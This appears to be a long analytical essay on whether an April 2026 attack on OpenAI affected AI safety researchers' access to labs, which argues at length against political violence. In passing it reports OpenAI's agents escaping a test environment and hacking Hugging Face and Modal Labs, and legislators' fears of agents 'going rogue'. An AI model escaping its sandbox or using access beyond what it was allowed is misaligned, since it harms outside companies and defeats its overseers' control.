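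Other evaluators also expected more access. In late September Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to place its own evaluators inside labs. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises labs for often letting outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Shallow access of this kind is an older problem than violence.

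No outside evaluator or campaign group appears to have said publicly that a lab cut it off after April, but this is weak evidence that none lost access. An evaluator that hoped to be invited back would have a reason to keep quiet, and a researcher whose emails went unanswered might never learn why. The groups that speak most in public are also the established ones, which labs had the least reason to fear.

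There is also some sign that conventional consulting firms could take over work the AI safety field now does. In September Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, more than a fifth of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give to all of AI safety in 2026. Anthropic did not present Accenture as a replacement for METR, whose access was growing at the same time.

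### Employees and executives kept talking about the danger

The same post predicted that staff might come to see a worried colleague as a security threat. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter released in July, suggests that many employees did not expect this. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to make a coordinated slowdown possible and were not asking for one immediately.

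By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list of signatories made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,300 in September.

On the first day, 267 signatories, almost a quarter of the total, were anonymous. The other 867 gave their names, less than four months after a man allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside OpenAI's offices. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid harassment by strangers or attention from journalists. Without a similar letter from before April, it is impossible to tell whether the attack made people more reluctant to give their names.

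In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Lab leaders did not treat this language as incitement. A few days later Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the rival lab xAI, soon said they agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

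On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. If Congress passed such a law, labs would have to give evaluators access, and an executive could no longer end it out of fear. But METR might still need somebody's trust to be chosen as an evaluator, as under the EU's AI Act.

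Some people in the field thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, praised him for publishing it but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. His proposal is close to what protest groups have been asking for, and it comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work is widely read in the industry. The attack evidently did not make asking for a pause unacceptable.

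All of this concerns people who already had a job or a reputation. A letter from employees is good evidence that insiders could still speak, but it is no evidence of how a lab would treat an unknown student with the same opinions.

### The channels with no good records

An attack should damage informal contact more than other kinds of access, but the evidence on informal contact is also the weakest. Extra guards and more cautious executives probably meant fewer casual visits and conversations with strangers. But labs do not publish visitor records, and nobody surveyed researchers before and after April about how often they met lab staff. Comparing one lab's visitor logs for March and May would be more informative than public statements.

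Slightly more is publicly known about government meetings. In February Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. No public record shows how many such meetings took place after April. PauseAI US had meetings planned with members of Congress within days of the attack, and there is no public account of whether anyone cancelled.

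Officials kept repeating the field's warnings. In September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that recent misbehaviour by AI agents should be "a warning shot to us all". They worried about models "going rogue", a fear very close to the one critics had blamed for the attack. Apollo's website also says its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified in the US Senate. Neither example proves that private meetings continued, because a politician can borrow a group's argument while avoiding its members.

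Coefficient Giving committed 86% as much money in August as in all of 2025, which makes a general retreat by the largest donor very unlikely. This does not rule out smaller donors quietly dropping a campaign group, or a trustee deciding not to enter the field.

Comparable evidence on recruitment is missing because MATS's latest figures predate the attack. Later figures would help, but applications could rise even if the attack had deterred some people, because the events of July and September have probably drawn many new people to the subject.

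### Why did labs cooperate more?

Events unrelated to violence gave labs strong reasons to invite outsiders in. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused training. After such a breach, a company needs credible outsiders to tell the public what went wrong.

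Amodei said he changed his mind in September because AI had started to speed up its own development and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. Coxon's resignation then brought the subject to a far larger audience. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that the break-in and that year's AI breakthroughs had made people receptive, so news of an ordinary resignation spread much further than news of earlier ones had.

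The midterm elections in November added political pressure. Transformer cites a poll from earlier in the year in which voters' overall opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration agency. Politicians therefore had a reason to listen to critics of AI whatever they thought of the attack, and companies had one to offer their own plan before Congress wrote its own. Amodei published his outline for legislation less than four weeks after the elections.

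The best way to reduce these confounders is to look only at the fourteen weeks between the attack and OpenAI's disclosure. In that period there was hostile rhetoric and more spending on security, and formal access continued in at least one case, METR's June test. The labs did not greatly expand access. This suggests that the attack did little harm to established evaluators, and that their access later grew mostly in response to the AI systems themselves. Access might have grown even faster without the attack, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

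The timing does not suggest that violence persuaded Altman to support a slowdown. Someone who favoured violence might point out that an attacker targeted him in April and that he supported a slowdown by September, but OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-in and is not known to have done so after the firebombing. Amodei's two reasons were both about AI, and his company had not been firebombed. Executives would be reluctant to admit that violence had influenced them, so their explanations are not conclusive, but the agents' behaviour explains both the decisions and their timing.

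### Did the field's response help?

People in AI safety condemned the attack quickly. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all intimidation and harassment. Many members of the public reacted differently. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the attack and asking how to contribute to the suspects' bail. An executive who read both reactions might reasonably have concluded that the AI safety field was less of a threat than the general public. That would be a real-world example of the contrast effect seen in experiments, but no executive is known to have said they thought this.

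Some groups in the field had earlier taken steps that were harder than condemning violence. Stop AI's leaders warned labs' security staff about Kirchner in November 2025, though doing so brought their own group terrible publicity. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want the work shut down.

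The warning about Kirchner was probably the most useful of these actions to a lab, because it gave security staff a name while they could still act. It also showed that a radical protest group would report one of its own founders. A gatekeeper who knew this would have less reason to think the movement shelters dangerous people.

It is unclear whether any of this preserved access. METR had no part in the warning, and its years of building relationships with labs are enough to explain its access in the autumn. A fair test would compare groups that condemned the attack with groups that did not, but the prominent groups all seem to have condemned it. We can say only that silence or approval would have given Krishnan's accusation much more force.

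Others wanted to prevent the next attack as well as condemn the last one. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos called for preventing radicalisation to be "an active, ongoing effort", because people can misread arguments about very high stakes as a justification for extreme action. Transformer's article argues that political organising helps prevent violence by giving angry people something lawful to do. It cites the climate movement, which grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that organising was the reason, and Andrew Critch takes the opposite view, that activism by non-experts leads to violence. Neither side has data on what people like the suspect would have done with more, or less, contact with a peaceful group.

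### How much can one failed attack show?

The invented example of a lab considering a visitor helps show what the events of April could and could not test. With one attacker among 50,000 believers, the expected harm from a visit would be $20,000. The lab would therefore allow the research visit, worth $200,000, but not the chat, worth $15,000. It would refuse the research visit only if the group had more than ten attackers, and even then it could vet the visitor instead.

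If this reasoning is right, formal access should have survived the April attacks, and it did. The losses should have been among strangers and newcomers, whose access nobody measured. The survival of formal access is therefore evidence against the broadest version of the prediction, that one attack closes the labs to everyone, but it is little evidence against the narrower version, that strangers and newcomers lose access.

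Even the sweeping version should lose only some of its credibility. Suppose someone gave it a 50% chance of being true, and thought a visible cut in formal access after one failed attack had a 30% chance if it were true and a 5% chance if it were false. Seeing no cut should lower their confidence to about 42%. These figures are invented too, but the change would be similarly small for any version in which most of the damage follows repeated or fatal attacks.

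A second or third attack would make it harder to treat the first as the act of one disturbed man, and would bring AI companies closer to the position of the businesses that abandoned Huntingdon Life Sciences. A death could matter even more. Altman was able to write about empathy for his critics on the day of the attack because his family was unharmed. If someone had died, his colleagues would have been deciding whom to let into the building while grieving.

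## Does the argument work for people who distrust the labs?

Losing access is a reason to oppose violence only if access is worth having. Some of the labs' harshest critics think it isn't. In their view, safety researchers who cooperate with frontier labs achieve little, make the companies look respectable and sometimes help them build dangerous systems faster. Someone who believes this might not mind losing that cooperation after an attack.

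### The case against working with labs

Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy. In November 2025 he told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry", because companies like Exxon had lied about fossil fuels. He complained that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as good and others as bad, when all are in the same race.

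Part of this complaint is about safetywashing. A lab that publishes safety research and invites evaluators in looks responsible, so lawmakers and other officials may feel less need to regulate it. The research may also attract talented people who would otherwise refuse to work there. One objection is that research on extinction is an odd form of advertising, since customers learn from it that the product might kill them, but the research can help the lab without impressing customers.

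Dependence can also soften criticism. METR's investigators admitted that concern about future invitations had affected how they drafted and redacted some of their work at OpenAI. Employees have even more to lose, and one who agrees with PauseAI may not want to say so in front of a manager. After a few years among colleagues who think the work should continue, they may no longer agree with it.

The most serious charge is that people worried about AI have sped it up. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned of extinction, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Some people who work with labs are also uncomfortable with this history. In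 a survey about the field's mistakes, the METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

### The case for working with them

People who defend cooperation say it gives them information, some influence over company decisions, and the chance to do work they couldn't do from outside. There is good evidence that it provides information and makes such work possible. METR had to see private examples to learn that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and nobody can test an unreleased model without the lab's permission. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht also defended the field's work with experts and officials as valuable, despite its shortcomings.

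The evidence of influence is more mixed. Safety staff have won computing power for their research, and Anthropic revised a risk report while METR was reviewing it. But several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and some said publicly that they had lost confidence in its leaders. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 suggests that people can have more influence by leaving, though people took his warning seriously partly because he had worked at two labs, so his influence still depended on his earlier access.

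Another common defence is that if a careful person refuses a job at a lab, a less careful one will take it. Scott Alexander examined the ethics of this in *What Deontological Bars?*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A deontological bar is a moral rule that people should keep even when breaking it seems likely to do good. Some supporters of a pause suspect that such a rule forbids helping any AI company, even the least reckless one. Alexander compared the problem to becoming a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. He concluded that people who work with labs are probably not breaking a moral rule, but admitted that his reasoning would also seem to excuse the guard.

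The dispute is easier to settle for particular kinds of access than for access in general. METR's October criticism of Anthropic is hard to dismiss as safetywashing, because it was public and embarrassed the company. A safety job at a lab is harder to defend if the lab never shares the results, since outsiders have to take the job's value on trust.

Even someone who thinks most access is harmful should not expect violence to end the harmful kind. The partners who help a lab's image most, such as well-known evaluators, are also the most likely to keep their access. Violence would also give the lab a better excuse for secrecy, so critics would know less about what it was doing. A critic who wants safety researchers to leave the labs would do better to persuade them to resign.

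### How inside and outside work can help each other

Many people think the field needs both insiders and campaigners. Campaigners can put pressure on politicians, which is harder for insiders because they have few votes to offer. But campaigners often need evidence from insiders, who can find out what a company is doing and work out a technically sensible rule.

Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, gives a good example of public pressure working. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, from people such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with helping to persuade 99 senators to vote to remove it. He thinks the opposition worked because it looked genuine, and that a movement built by AI safety funders would have been easier to dismiss.

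Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on AI activism, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from having groups that share a broad goal but use different tactics. Her example was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, but Rogers's organisation credits them with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, looks to the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure on lawmakers with growing popular support. That campaign took two decades to win a ban, which would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

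The events of 2026 fit this middle view fairly well, since labs opened up to evaluators as public worry about AI grew. Some prominent insiders have also moved towards campaigning. Nate Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March, although his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long treated public persuasion as a distraction.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with larger groups of voters. On that view, violence would hurt AI safety even if every lab had already refused to work with it, because violence could drive those voters away.

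### Why campaigners would suffer too

*You can't trust violence*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, opposes violence for reasons that don't depend on anyone having access to a lab. Its author accuses AI companies of "recklessly and criminally endangering all of us", but phoned them in 2025 to warn their security teams about Sam Kirchner. The post predicts that violence would help opponents discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. It also predicts that AI would become a security matter, which would hinder public oversight and international cooperation.

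Campaign groups are also more exposed than evaluators in some ways, because they grow by letting strangers join. The March protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, so losing a few frightened supporters would have been noticeable. Alexander thinks peaceful movements already spend an inordinate amount of effort keeping out violent people trying to join. Each attack would make that work harder, and a group that responded by vetting everyone would grow more slowly.

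*Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy* adds the risks of surveillance and seized assets. It also warns that once the public associated AI safety with violence, an opponent could stage an attack and blame the movement. The movement would then struggle to prove its innocence. No evidence suggests that anyone has done this, but some opponents have openly taunted AI safety advocates for not being violent.

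Yudkowsky collected examples of these taunts in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that people who want AI to advance quickly would not encourage attacks if they thought attacks would work, so the taunts suggest that violence helps their side. This reasoning is slightly oversimplified, since some people post taunts just for fun.

His account of guilt by association is more persuasive. He thinks it makes sense for society to punish a faction that seems to benefit from violence, even if its leaders condemn it. Otherwise leaders could secretly send assassins and then disown them. But if the punishment is too harsh, opponents have a reason to provoke an attack. Campaigners can therefore lose support over an attack they did nothing to encourage, even when the people judging them are being fairly sensible.

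### Would the same reasoning discourage lawful protest?

If people should avoid violence because it embarrasses researchers, perhaps they should avoid embarrassing protests too. Leicht comes close to this conclusion. Because few people know the arguments for AI safety in detail, he expects a movement's most visible activities to shape what everyone else thinks of the field. Opponents would use the movement's worst moments against policy groups, especially if the same donors funded both. He doubts the public would clearly distinguish the movement from those groups. He advises funders and credible organisations to stay away from movement-building.

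His alternative is groups with narrower causes, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with campaigning against child sexual abuse material. So he does not want to silence the public, but his advice would leave a group like PauseAI with few donors or respectable allies.

After the April attack, PauseAI argued that frightened people look for ways to act and that a peaceful movement gives them one. Without such movements, it said, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. The suspect's case doesn't confirm or refute this, since he had joined PauseAI's server but never took part in its campaigns.

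A better answer to Leicht is that protest and violence have very different harms and benefits. A peaceful march outside a lab gives nobody a reason to fear for their life, so the lab has no security reason to turn away researchers with similar beliefs. The march may embarrass those researchers, but it may also win votes, recruits or a better law. An attack is very unlikely to bring such benefits. So someone can use the access argument to oppose a badly chosen protest without opposing protest in general.

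Asking peaceful groups to be careful about their language is also reasonable. Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that people should stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the labs brought an attack on themselves. But he defended the right to say that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, if the speaker believes it, because that is a claim about cause and effect. He thought some of PauseAI's statement was unwise, including its description of itself as the peaceful path. His limits would still allow lawful protest and plain warnings about extinction.

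Gatekeepers may not distinguish so carefully between violence and peaceful protest. Anthropic's job postings put activism on the same list of threats as terrorism. A funder who already disliked protest could use an attack as an excuse to cut off peaceful campaigners. Anyone who uses the access argument should therefore say plainly that it applies only to violence, because other people have reasons to extend it to peaceful protest.

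### Who benefits from the argument?

The people who use access the most have an interest in protecting it. METR needs invitations from labs, and lab employees have salaries, shares and professional standing. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* commented that the AI safety community is "mostly getting rich off AI", and that this must affect its judgement. The reader admitted to being biased the other way, because they were losing money to AI.

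The suspicion is fair, but many people with little or no access to protect reach the same conclusion about violence. Stop AI and PauseAI, which both want to stop the labs' work, condemned the attack, Goldman reported. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that warns of grave risks from AI, also condemned it, saying violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). These groups had an interest in avoiding blame, so they were not neutral either. But people who think insiders' privileges are harmful would have little reason to agree with the argument's conclusion if it were only a defence of those privileges.

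Self-interest is more likely to make people overestimate what access achieves. Someone who has spent five years building a relationship with a lab will find it hard to accept that the relationship changed nothing. Self-interest could also tempt insiders to treat blunt criticism as a threat to access when it is only awkward for them.

The same caution applies to company leaders. After the attack, Altman asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric, which would also benefit his heavily criticized company. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that he and other AI executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was right to want less violence, but critics can still make claims that he has made himself.

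### What if access has already gone?

The access argument gives people a reason not to attack anyone only as long as an attack would make the field lose something valuable. If every lab cut off every safety researcher, this particular reason would seem to disappear.

The argument is probably weaker for people who distrust the labs, but it still applies. Without the labs, AI safety could still work with officials, courts, voters and donors, and violence could drive them away too. Lost access can also return, as it did at British animal research laboratories, but another attack would make that less likely. *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy* argues that even in a desperate situation, a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would be an enormous loss. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who think disaster is likely can still have a great deal to lose.

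More importantly, losing one reason against violence does not create a reason for it. Executives, researchers and security guards have a right not to be burned or shot, whether or not their employer works with METR. Mowshowitz wrote that violence would be "immoral even if it were effective". Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos told The Philadelphia Inquirer that violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving".

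Some people accept the rule against killing in ordinary life but think the possible death of everyone changes it. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons to keep the rule even then. The person planning the killing may be wrong about its effects. And even if they are right, far more people believe they can predict such effects than actually can. Suppose 1,000 people are each certain that a particular killing would save lives, and ten of them are right. If all 1,000 act, 990 killings will save nobody. The ten have no reliable way to know that they are not among the 990, so the only workable rule is that everyone refrains.

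Alexander thinks people might be justified in breaking such a rule if keeping it would mean certain defeat by an enemy who ignores it, but he doesn't think a few attacks bring a society to that point. In the dispute over AI, threats have come from more than one side. The AI critic Gary Marcus said in April that an investor had called for violence against him. On Alexander's reasoning, that threat would not excuse an attack on the investor.

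### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky wants the labs' most dangerous work to stop, and his argument against violence doesn't depend on keeping their cooperation. It starts with who would be in danger. If a product harms only its buyers, he would usually let them decide whether to use it. If it also harms people nearby, as cigarettes do, a city or country can make its own rules. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban would have to work everywhere.

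He then compares AI with other causes. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, so partial success does some good. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people whom superintelligence might kill, because the remaining researchers would carry on. At most, everyone would die slightly later. He therefore thinks an attack on one person or company cannot solve the problem, however desperate the attacker is.

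He thinks an international treaty could solve it. Governments would gather the specialised chips needed for the most advanced AI into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. They would say so clearly in advance so that nobody misjudged them, because he wants this force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". His model is the effort to limit nuclear weapons, which slowed their spread without a world dictatorship.

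Critics have often described this as a call to bomb data centres. Yudkowsky replies that most people can tell the difference between asking for a law and asking for street violence.

Some readers challenged the distinction. One from Russia wrote that governments there make laws everyone is bound to break, so officials can punish anyone they like, and lawful force is neither predictable nor avoidable. Yudkowsky had said he was describing a well-run state, not every actual country, so the objection limits his claim more than it refutes it. A treaty would also depend more on whether governments expect each other to enforce it than on whether citizens trust their courts.

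Another reader asked, "And when the Law refuses to act?" A commenter answered that private violence would mean fighting the American and Chinese armed forces, which would be much harder than winning a vote. The reader also assumes that lawful means have failed, but in late 2026 they plainly have not. California has a law on frontier AI, the European Commission can inspect models, and the head of a leading lab has asked Congress for binding rules. This may be too weak or too slow, but people who think so can still campaign for more.

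A third reader thought Yudkowsky had been too dismissive of partial measures. If Google's lab closed, the reader argued, governments might gain months in which to agree on global rules. The objection is reasonable, but it supports local laws and peaceful campaigns more than attacks. As another reader replied, some local efforts build the coalition that a treaty needs, and political violence makes that harder.

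### Do practical arguments make morality look optional?

Yudkowsky illustrates his point by asking how sure you would have to be that your child had cancer before you started killing puppies. He answers that certainty makes no difference, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. Some readers were uneasy with this style of argument because it leaves open whether he would object to killing puppies if it did work.

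One long comment tried to explain the unease by saying that most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong. Someone who instead analyzes at length whether it works seems to have abandoned ordinary morality, and might do anything if the analysis came out differently. The commenter suspected, but was not sure, that ordinary rules still hold in an emergency because that is when people most need to trust one another. The comment also said that when people asked Yudkowsky whether he would support terrorism if it worked, he said no and pointed them to an older essay on why ends do not justify means among humans.

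In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz called the suspicion unfair. He wrote that nearly everyone already agrees violence is immoral, so people spend their time on the less obvious point that it would fail. He argued that critics who demand a separate statement that violence would be wrong even if it worked are setting a standard nobody applies to other subjects.

*Taking political violence seriously*, a 2026 post replying to both men, makes the opposite complaint. It describes a friend who refused to believe that superintelligence was possible, because believing it would make him want to kill the people building it. The post treats violence as immoral but calls this "beside the point" when talking to someone who believes that the stakes outweigh morality. Such a person needs better practical arguments than the one about puppies, since frightening researchers could conceivably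 slow them down. The post argues that even organised violence would be less realistic than a worldwide ban, because it would need enormous cooperation in complete secrecy, whereas people can work towards a ban openly and one law at a time.

That is a sensible way to talk to the friend, but the post also shows the danger of leaving morality out. Its author can "see the argument" for pressing an imaginary button that would stop AI development indefinitely but kill millions of people. The button is assumed to work, so practical objections can't rule out pressing it, and a moral objection is needed.

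The evidence that violence fails is also too uncertain to be the whole case against it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research, gave an 80% chance that violent protest doesn't work, but only a 40% chance that it backfires. Another reader thought even 80% was too confident because the data are so poor. Those odds are good enough to guide a campaign's choice of tactics, but people wouldn't feel safe near someone who was only 80% sure that they shouldn't be violent.
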